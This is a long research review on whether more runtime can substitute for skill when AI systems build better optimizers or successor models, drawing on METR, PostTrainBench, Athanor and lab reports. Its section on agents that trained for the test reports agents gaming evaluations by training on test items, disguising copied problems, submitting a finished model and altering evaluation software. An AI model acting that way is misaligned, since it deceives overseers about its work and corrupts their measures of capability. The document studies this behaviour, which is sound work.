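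Reasoning models suggest how much this thinking may matter. On METR's larger set, GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain of thought before it answers, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released 11 months later, had a horizon of about two hours. The theorems on serial depth give a reason to expect a large difference, but this isn't a clean comparison, because the two models' training differed in other ways and GPT-4o, as an agent, could still write text between its actions. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to test one model with and without written reasoning on the same tasks.

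*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the growth differently, using a 2025 estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, with a plausible range of 31 to 71 percent. It attributes the rest to increased computation. If horizons grow by a factor of 6.9 a year, algorithms contribute a factor of about 2.4 and computation about 2.8. Neither factor measures the effect of running the same model for longer with the same algorithms.

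### What the trend leaves open about a fixed system

Each point on METR's graph is a different model, plotted by release date. A doubling time of 131 days means that, if the trend continues, the best model 131 days from now will have twice the horizon of today's best. Running today's model for 131 days would be a different experiment, closer to the ones on AutoLab and EdgeBench, where some models soon stopped improving.

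METR has also proposed a measure that, unlike the time horizon, varies the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the amount of money at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that amount. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. On that project, a larger budget helped people more than it helped the agents.

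The trend matters to the argument from limited skill mainly because it can quickly make a safety judgement out of date. A developer might decide that a model is too weak to build a dangerous successor because its horizon is 12 hours, but if horizons double every 131 days, a replacement released a year later would have a horizon of about 83 hours.

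## Experiments in which the product is an optimizer

In the experiments most directly relevant to the argument from limited skill, an automated system builds a learning algorithm or trains a model. The simplest of these systems made random changes to a short program and, after trillions of attempts, produced a learning method that beats a simple human design on a narrow task. The most sophisticated, a team of language-model agents with 32 graphics processors (GPUs), brought a small general-purpose model up to the standard of its vendor's own version in about four days. Neither system produced anything better than itself at most tasks.

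### Evolving a learning algorithm from school mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved complete learning algorithms in *AutoML-Zero*. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set the starting values, one that made a prediction, and one that learned from the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations from school mathematics, such as addition, sine and multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out calculus, so a program that learned by following a gradient (the direction in which small changes to its weights reduce its error fastest) had to work out the gradient from simpler operations.

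The main experiments started from empty programs. In each cycle, a computer picked ten programs at random, copied the one with the best score, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change might add a line, alter a number or scramble one of the three parts. The search used no information about what any line did, so it had almost no skill per step.

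Good programs are very rare in this space. Even when the researchers allowed only the necessary operations, only about one random program in 10 million beat the standard method at fitting a linear relationship, one of the easiest tasks. For other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in a trillion. Finding such programs by chance is equivalent to guessing 23 to 40 bits correctly. Evolution was five times as efficient as random guessing on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

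On tasks that needed a small neural network, random guessing found nothing, but evolution succeeded. When the researchers scored programs on a single task, the winning program had the correct weights written into it. With 100 tasks that each had different correct weights, the winning program had to learn them, and evolution reinvented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network.

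In the main experiments, programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. In 13 of 20 runs, evolution found a program that beat a two-layer neural network designed by hand. The best program classified 84.06 percent of full-size test pictures correctly, versus 82.22 percent for the hand-designed network, which the researchers had tuned with as much computation as the whole search used. It also beat that network on three other collections of pictures. The techniques it had rediscovered included adding noise to the pictures and combining the weights from many stages of training.

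Each of these runs used 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, each run covered roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs. A single core would have needed about 137 years to do the same work. Computing time did replace skill here, but nearly all of that time came from running many cores in parallel.

Even trillions of independent guesses would probably have failed. The winning program had about 17 lines after an automatic clean-up, and choosing 17 operations at random from the 58 available would produce that exact sequence about once in 10^30 tries. Many other programs would have worked equally well, so the odds of finding a working one were better than that. Evolution's main advantage, however, was that incomplete versions of the program already scored better than their rivals, so the search could find the missing parts a few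 at a time.

People also built a lot of knowledge into the search. They decided that a learning algorithm has three parts and processes one example at a time. They wrote software that detected duplicate programs and abandoned poor ones early, and they rewrote by hand some lines that worked only by coincidence on the small training tasks. Their choices also limited what the search could find. The search space didn't include convolution, which good image classifiers of the time depended on, so no amount of extra time would have produced one that could compete with them.

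### A learning rule trained like a network

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour according to an update rule, which experts normally write as equations. In *disco rl* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the equations with a neural network and trained that network as well.

The network starts with random weights, so at first the rule is useless. Hundreds of agents, each in its own game or simulated world, use the rule to learn. The software then calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' later performance, and adjusts the rule to improve it. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, and the rule determines what they come to predict. In the finished system, the agents predicted large upcoming rewards and how varied their own future choices would be.

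The search space is every possible setting of the network's weights. The method keeps adjusting a single rule, so it has no real counterpart to the trillions of candidate programs in AutoML-Zero. Each adjustment follows a gradient, which makes it far better informed than a random change.

The researchers trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games and then used it to train agents in two sets of environments that were not part of its own training. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all 103 environments and tested both versions on three further games, including the complicated dungeon game NetHack. On a range of tests, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-written rules. The rules improved with more varied environments and more total experience, so a longer search produced a better optimizer.

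The method had improved a lot in five years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained an earlier rule only on toy environments. The rule transferred to Atari games, but the paper described its performance there only as non-trivial.

People designed less of the rule itself than they did for earlier reinforcement learning methods, but more of the system for finding it. They chose the environments, all of which give a numerical reward, and designed the process that calculates the adjustments. The search had an excellent verifier because a better rule leads to higher game scores.

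### Language models that propose the changes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps the loop of changing programs, testing them and selecting the best, but a language model writes the changes. The model has learned from a great deal of existing code and research, so its changes are much more likely to be useful than random ones.

In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to look for better ways to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. A common method for these games is regret minimization, in which a program plays many rounds and shifts towards the moves that would have worked better. AlphaEvolve found a variant called VAD-CFR, which discounts earlier rounds in a way that depends on how volatile the results are. The variant beat the best existing algorithms, and a human designer wouldn't find its mechanism intuitive.

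Here people supplied a language model trained on earlier researchers' work, a family of known algorithms to start from, and games with clear scores. AutoML-Zero started with far less knowledge.

In its review of related work, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaEvolve with genuine discoveries, but notes that in AlgoTune, a test of speeding up numerical programs, language models achieved moderate gains without inventing new algorithms.

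### Agents that train models

In the main experiment in *PostTrainBench*, an agent has the much broader job of post-training a base model. A base model can only continue text, and post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions and answers questions. The agent gets a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, one test to prepare it for, internet access, and ten hours on one GPU, but no training data or starter code. The experiment uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, use of software tools, creative writing and medical advice.

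The overall score gives more weight to tests on which official post-training brings smaller gains:

| Version of the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5 percent |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 percent |
| Trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 percent |
| Official versions from the companies that made them | 51.1 percent |

The best agent tripled the score of the base models, but much of this gain probably came from teaching them to answer in the required format. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25 percent, the untrained models scored 8.5 percent. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the overall average to 18.1 percent without any training, so the agent's ten hours of work gained only about five points more than this.

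Agents sometimes outperformed the companies on narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. The comparison favours the agent, because it only had to improve one score while Google was training a model for many uses.

More time helped up to a point. After an hour, agents had reached 10 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but agents often stopped before they had used ten. Newer models made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent. Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1 percent, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 percent. Opus 4.5 had levelled off halfway through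 its run, so a longer run probably wouldn't have brought it to Opus 4.6's score.

Longer thinking had mixed effects. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8 to 17.8 percent but lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's from 19.7 to 17.2 percent, even though it nearly doubled the latter's token use. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max had to summarise its context more often and lost information as a result.

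#### Agents that trained for the test

Some agents raised their scores by cheating. In one set of runs, a language model that reviewed the agents' work flagged 23 cases. Twelve of these were in 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best-performing agent. Some agents trained on the test questions. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to detect. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted a company's finished model instead. Runs with detected cheating received the base model's score, so detected cheating doesn't explain the 23.2 percent.

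Long runs may make cheating more likely. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI model. After hours of failed attempts, it generated data that way anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. An agent that builds a successor by raising a test score can therefore spend its extra time finding ways to cheat on the test, and the resulting model may be no more capable.

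### Why extra time went into the same strategy

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what the agents did in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. It defined an agent's strategy as its training method, data source and order of training stages. Execution was everything else, such as fixing bugs, cleaning data and adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights.

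The agents were good at execution but rarely changed strategy. Of 3,557 transitions from one training experiment to the next, only 74 (2.1 percent) involved a new strategy. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could identify the data source in fewer than half of the relevant experiments. But they could see the training method directly, and it changed in only 35 transitions.

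An agent's first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code usually adjusted all the model's weights, while those in OpenAI's Codex CLI usually trained a small set of additional weights. Both are forms of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Agents mostly kept to their first choice even on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the models they trained solved almost no problems.

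#### More information and more tokens

The researchers then ran their own experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.6 agents had ten hours on four GPUs to train a base model with 1.7 billion weights. They gave some agents a research journal, a library of advice on training, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. On average, agents with these aids closed 75.1 percent of the gap between the base model and the official version, compared with 48.6 percent for agents without them.

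However, the aids didn't lead the agents to change strategy. In one run for each of three tests, the second agent made 22 suggestions about execution and 21 about strategy. The main agent adopted all the execution suggestions but none of the strategy ones. In the programming run, it wrote the code for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and instead trained 14 versions with supervised fine-tuning.

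The agents with aids also used about two to nine times as many tokens, and later tokens helped much less than earlier ones. On school mathematics, about 90 percent of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more solved problem out of 30, which could easily be chance.

#### A single instruction to switch

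To find out whether a better strategy was available, the researchers took one finished run for each test, restarted it from a point partway through, and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. Each alternative included reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and training favours answers that a program marks as correct. The agent had the same remaining time as in the original run. In a third version, the researchers asked the agent to reconsider its strategy but didn't suggest one.

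| Test | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told which strategy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47.8 percent | 48.0 percent | 65.2 percent |
| Programming | 52.0 percent | 31.7 percent | 62.8 percent |
| AIME | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The largest gain from a named alternative was 17.44 points, on school mathematics. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it continued with supervised fine-tuning each time. Each test was run only once, and the researchers chose the moment and the alternative after seeing how the original run had gone. The results show that the agent could have done better with the time it had, but they don't measure the average benefit of switching. Some agents that switched on their own in the PostTrainBench runs got worse results.

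The agent could carry out the better strategy but did not experiment enough to identify it. Lim and colleagues sort training methods into five kinds, so choosing one takes only a little over two bits of information, which an agent could obtain by trying all five. This agent had enough time for several experiments but used it on variations of one method.

This limits what extra time can do for an agent left to itself, but a developer who wants better results could work around this limit with a short program that makes the agent try each method in turn. Lim and colleagues propose something similar, in which the agent must decide after every evaluation whether to continue with its current method or switch. Their results suggest that asking may not be enough, and that the program would sometimes have to force a switch.

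Choosing a strategy at the start didn't solve the problem either. When a human reviewer told an agent to use reinforcement learning on AIME from the beginning, it did so competently, reached its best score early, and spent the rest of the run adjusting the method.

### Four agents and four days

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), from a team at ByteDance and three American universities, reported a much stronger result. The team gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, and asked them to raise its average score on six tests as far as possible. Each agent had eight GPUs. The agents worked for 104 hours, and the experiment cost about $12,000, of which only about $1,100 was for running the agents.

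The six tests covered mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, instruction following, and household tasks in a text-based simulation. A single model had to improve on all of them. The agents couldn't use another model as a teacher, and people gave them no research advice. After the run, the researchers also scored the model on six similar tests that the agents didn't know existed.

| Model | Tests used during the run | Hidden tests |
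|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Model trained by the agents | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Vendor's version without extended reasoning | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Vendor's best reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model performed about as well as the vendor's ordinary version, with a small lead that is within the margin of error on both sets of tests. It was better at programming and household tasks, and worse at mathematics and logic. The household tasks had a large effect on the comparison. In an earlier measurement with a shorter limit on answers, leaving them out put the agents' model about four points behind on both sets. The vendor's reasoning version remained far ahead of the agents' model.

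The agents probably did not mainly learn to exploit the visible tests, because in the earlier measurement their model closed 97 percent of the gap between the base model and the vendor's version on the hidden tests. The provided starter code, run without any research, closed 30 percent.

#### What the agents did

The successful recipe combined four known methods. The scores below come from the earlier measurement, and each is the best that the final model's ancestors had reached by that stage.

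1. The agents trained the base model to imitate worked solutions from public data, which brought it to 49.7.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised the score to 61.7.
3. They averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained, and then moved the result further away from the base model. This gave 65.5.
4. They had the merged model answer training problems, kept its shortest correct answers, and trained it on those. After more averaging, the final score was 66.1.

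The starter code already included programs for the first three methods. The agents chose the data, the order and the details, and some of the details required diagnosing problems in training. One agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as it had to on five of the six tests. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model chose tokens with some randomness in its practice answers and so rarely got stuck. The agent changed the training so that the model always chose the most likely token in about a quarter of its practice answers. In a small check, the number of answers stuck in a loop fell from 86 to 18. With this change and a new set of problems, the agent's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents adopted the method within hours.

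For nearly 16 hours, the agents read each other's files but didn't exchange models. The human operator then told them the result would count for the whole team. One agent fetched a teammate's model less than a minute later. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined training from several agents. The message contained no research advice, but it changed how the agents worked, so the run included useful human intervention.

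#### One recipe and a flattening curve

Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. It supplied 76 to 87 percent of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27, but they never compared two sources under otherwise equal conditions. At hour 36, one agent noticed how much they all depended on this collection and trained a new line of models on other data. The new line's score stayed near 55 while the team's best was near 62, so the agent gave up on it. Another attempt with different data also failed.

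Those failures don't show that the first choice was best, because the alternatives had received much less work than the main line and the agents dropped each after a single round of experiments. Four copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, much as copies that vote on a step tend to make the same mistakes.

The team's best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days. Reaching 60 cost about $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. In the last two days, the agents added no new training data to the line of models that led to the final one. The gains in that period came from merging closely related models and training them on their own answers.

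Under the logistic power law from *Long-Horizon Scaling*, the last three days imply a growth exponent of about 0.2. At that rate, the team would have needed another four to seven months to match the vendor's reasoning version. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a single run. If the run had continued, the curve might have flattened completely, or a new idea might have made it steeper.

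### Why the two results differ

The agents in *PostTrainBench* fell far short of the official models, and those in *Athanor* matched one seven months later. It is tempting to credit the newer model, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | PostTrainBench | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One, at best Claude Opus 4.6 | Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Time | Up to 10 hours | 104 hours |
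| GPU time | Up to 10 GPU-hours | About 3,100 GPU-hours |
| Help provided | No starter code or data | Starter code, a pool of public data and software that ran the jobs |
| Goal | One test per model | Six abilities in one model |

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The tests and the averaging methods also differed, so the scores can't be compared directly.

Hardware must account for part of the difference. Each agent in *Athanor* spent 4.4 to 8.5 hours on its first full round of fine-tuning, on a machine with eight GPUs. If that round used all eight GPUs, it took at least three times as much GPU time as an entire PostTrainBench run. The team had used nearly 300 GPU-hours by the time its score reached 50.

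Better tools also help, and *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests their effect more cleanly. It gave agents workflows and programs written by people with experience in training models, and kept PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 percent, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.1 to 19.6 percent. With the tools, DeepSeek did about as well as GPT-5.4 did without them in the same agent software, so the human knowledge in the tools made up for the difference in skill between the two models without a longer time limit. But 26.9 percent is only about half the official models' score, so tools alone don't explain the result in *Athanor*.

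The effect of using a newer model is harder to judge. Lim and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5, which is newer than Opus 4.6, in six preliminary ten-hour runs. Its best run scored 54.3 percent on the programming test, against an average of 32 percent for Opus 4.6. In one AIME run, it spent about 72 percent of its time investigating why training was slow. In some runs, it trained on test data or changed the official evaluation software. The newer model therefore didn't reliably produce a good result within ten hours.

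Working as a team probably also helped. Before the agents merged each other's models, the best score from one agent's training was 61.7, and merging raised it to 65.5. But Zhou and colleagues didn't run four agents without sharing, or one agent with all 32 GPUs, so the benefit of teamwork is uncertain. They also ran the experiment only once.

Both studies found that agents settle early on an approach. The Opus 5.5 agents in *Athanor* were almost as rigid in their choice of data as the older agents that Lim and colleagues studied were in their choice of method. But they moved from imitation to reinforcement learning without being told to, which most of the older agents never did. This could be because Opus 5.5 is better at research, because it had time for both methods, or because the starter code made switching easy.

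### How strong the products are

All of these products are optimizers in some sense, or contain one. The learning algorithms search for better weights or better moves, and a trained language model can steer towards a goal when it acts through tools. A strong optimizer also has to outperform its designer, and here the results differ:

| Product | What it outperforms | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved image-learning program | A simple network designed by hand | Task-family, in a very narrow family |
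| Discovered reinforcement learning rule | Many rules written by experts | Task-family |
| VAD-CFR, found by AlphaEvolve | Earlier algorithms for games with hidden information | Task-family |
| Models trained for one test by PostTrainBench agents | The official version, in a few cases | None shown |
| General-purpose model trained in *Athanor* | Level with the vendor's ordinary version | None shown |

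The task-family ratings depend on who counts as the designer. Random mutation can't classify a picture at all, so the evolved program beats it trivially. The reinforcement learning rule is a better example, because it matched or beat the work of human experts who had spent years on the same problem. None of the three algorithms can do anything outside its task family. The reinforcement learning rule can train an agent to play NetHack, but it can't write a program or design another rule.

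The models that agents trained have a wider range of abilities, but they are far weaker overall than the agents. Neither *PostTrainBench* nor *Athanor* includes the agents' own scores on the tests, but the difference isn't in serious doubt. The *Athanor* model solved 38 percent of its competition mathematics problems, whereas the agents that trained it could plan and run a research project for four days. When an agent's model beats the vendor's version of the same small model, the agent has outperformed the vendor at training, but that doesn't make the model stronger than the agent.

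These results don't show that the agents were unable to train something stronger than themselves. The researchers chose small base models so that the agents could run many experiments, which limited how capable the result could be. The agents also relied on base models that companies had already trained, and much of the public data in *Athanor* came from stronger models. The agents in these experiments never had a base model as capable as their own, so it remains open whether the same recipe would produce a strong optimizer at the general level with one.

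## What AI laboratories report, and the bottlenecks outside thinking

The agents in *PostTrainBench* and *Athanor* trained small models, but AI companies also use agents to develop their most capable models. The companies use many agents, with human help, so their reports are weak evidence about what one system could do running alone for a long time. The reports are better evidence about what slows research once thinking takes little time. Experiments cause part of the delay, because they take the same time however fast an agent thinks.

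### What agents do at OpenAI

In OpenAI's November report, the success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours was 46 percent, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. For its earlier estimates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how each task turned out and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to its September report.

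The results vary a great deal with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives three further figures from the November report, which the table adds to OpenAI's own summary:

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Communication | 69 percent |
| Analysis | 58 percent |
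| Building research infrastructure | 43 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Writing code that serves models | 25 percent |

Monitoring a training run can take days but presumably consists mostly of simple checks, so an agent can work for a long time without needing much skill at any step.

The rise since March doesn't show the effect of extra runtime, because OpenAI's models also improved during those months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that, according to the company, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In the six months before the September report, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

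Total runtime has grown greatly, but much of it comes from agents running in parallel. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At peak times, two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once.

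Most of the important ideas still came from people. The researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

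A small experiment outside the companies gives more direct evidence of how agents handle a long, open-ended assignment. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both runs ended hours early with more than half the budget for AI use unspent, although the researchers had encouraged the agents to use it all. When their own automated reviews found faults, the agents mostly added caveats.

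There were only two cases, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result resembles the behaviour of the agents that trained models in *PostTrainBench*. A longer deadline would probably have done little for agents that didn't use the time they had.

### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic as a whole, rather than on individual tasks, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the main conclusions. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident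 that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it.

One basis for this estimate is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members, who said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. However, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

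Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that Anthropic had denied a small number of its data requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

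The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

Even if METR is right, the doubling comes from skilled people using increasingly skilled models. McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The assessment therefore shows that AI can shorten the time to a better successor, but it doesn't measure how much a weak system would gain from working longer.

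### Long projects in mathematics

Mathematics offers some of the best examples of long AI projects, because a proof checker is close to a perfect verifier. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from a well-understood family. These zeros, the inputs at which the function equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

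Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long Claude ran on the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, describes a timeline by Alpöge that begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends 41 calendar days later, on 16 November, with a proof of a more general version. Alpöge hasn't released his prompts or computing budget, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so we don't know how many tokens or copies of Claude he used.

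The human contribution is clearer. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student and had spent years learning the tools he might need. By his account, he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then contributed dozens of steps that astonished him, including the right length for a chain of operations, called theta lifts, on which the argument depends.

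The proof checker, Lean, confirmed that every step in 17 million lines of code follows from the ones before, and within a day two independent groups had announced full confidence in the result. A checker like this lets people accept a proof before they understand it. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says he doesn't understand this one yet and still has to do that work. Alpöge acknowledges that he hasn't mastered all of its mathematics either. But Lean played no part in choosing the approach, and it can't distinguish a promising failed attempt from a hopeless one.

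In an earlier attempt on the same problem, in August 2026, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it did produce a new partial result about the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself check them, while people offered little beyond encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the full hypothesis, so more work along the same lines would probably not have helped.

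The later attempt could also draw on OpenAI's October result, and Claude may have improved in between, so it is unclear how much Alpöge's guidance helped. To isolate the effect of time, a comparison would need to give the same model the same guidance and vary only how long it runs.

A third project shows that a long run can finish a large job when the plan already exists. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and mathematicians expected that translating the proof into Lean would take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days and proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Lean could check each theorem separately, so mistakes in one part of the project didn't have to spread to the others.

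The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* adds that the same agents had failed at this task before they had a platform for coordinating their work. They succeeded with the platform and only a few short human instructions about priorities. Organising the run better therefore mattered a great deal, even with the model's weights unchanged.

None of these projects shows that time can replace skill. Claude was among the most capable systems in the world, so it would achieve a lot in six weeks even if time only multiplied skill. Testing whether time can replace skill would require giving a much weaker model the same guidance and proof checker and letting it run for a hundred or a thousand times as long.

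Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, treats formal mathematics as a special case because machines can generate endless training problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world. Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the Riemann proof. He expects the methods to generalise to anything that can be tested definitively, including making AI better at making AI. Both could be right, since a reliable test of a new training method may still take weeks of computing.

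### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same holds for a research project. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose thinking takes 60 percent of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster. The whole project then goes 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5, times faster. Making thinking a million times faster would hardly change this, because the other 40 percent would still take as long as before.

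Suppose that a project to build a better AI system needs 50 training runs of ten hours each, and that the design of each run depends on the result of the last. The runs take 500 hours, or about three weeks, however fast the agent thinks. If a human team spent 15 hours planning each run, the project would take 1,250 hours. An agent that thinks 100 times faster would cut the planning to 7.5 hours in total, but the project would still take 507.5 hours. More computers would help only if they made each run shorter.

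METR found that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. Amdahl's law could explain part of this gap. If both figures were accurate and nothing else had changed, the law would imply that the accelerated work originally took up about 55 percent of the research time. But METR considers such self-reports hard to interpret, and people may overestimate their gains.

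An earlier assessment by METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about code. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code, and METR worked out which combinations of assumptions fit that number. In one, code is of little use without other work, such as deciding what to test. AI has made coding at least 23 times faster, but researchers write only eight times as much code because they shift time to the other work. In the alternative, AI speeds up coding by less, but extra code is more valuable. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates more modestly that AI makes engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster.

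OpenAI expects the same shift within its own research. It writes that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also says computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of each kind of work stays fixed, but it can change. An agent that thinks for longer might achieve with 20 training runs what a hurried researcher does with 50, much as the physicists in Yudkowsky's story extract more from each frame. A system of limited skill is more likely to need extra runs. If it chooses its experiments so badly that it needs 5,000 successive runs instead of 50, they will take nearly six years.

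### Whether research labour can replace computing power

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output is

*Y* = (*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

Here *K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *a* sets how much weight computing power has. The elasticity is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but when it is below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. Amdahl's law has the same form as the case where *σ* is 0.5.

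The exact value matters enormously for a future in which AI makes research labour abundant. If labour has a weight of 60 percent and computing power stays fixed, the formula gives these increases in the speed of research:

| Elasticity *σ* | 100 times as much labour | 10,000 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.7 | 5.5 times | 7.9 times | 8.5 times |
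| 1 | 16 times | 250 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 41 times | 3,600 times | No ceiling |

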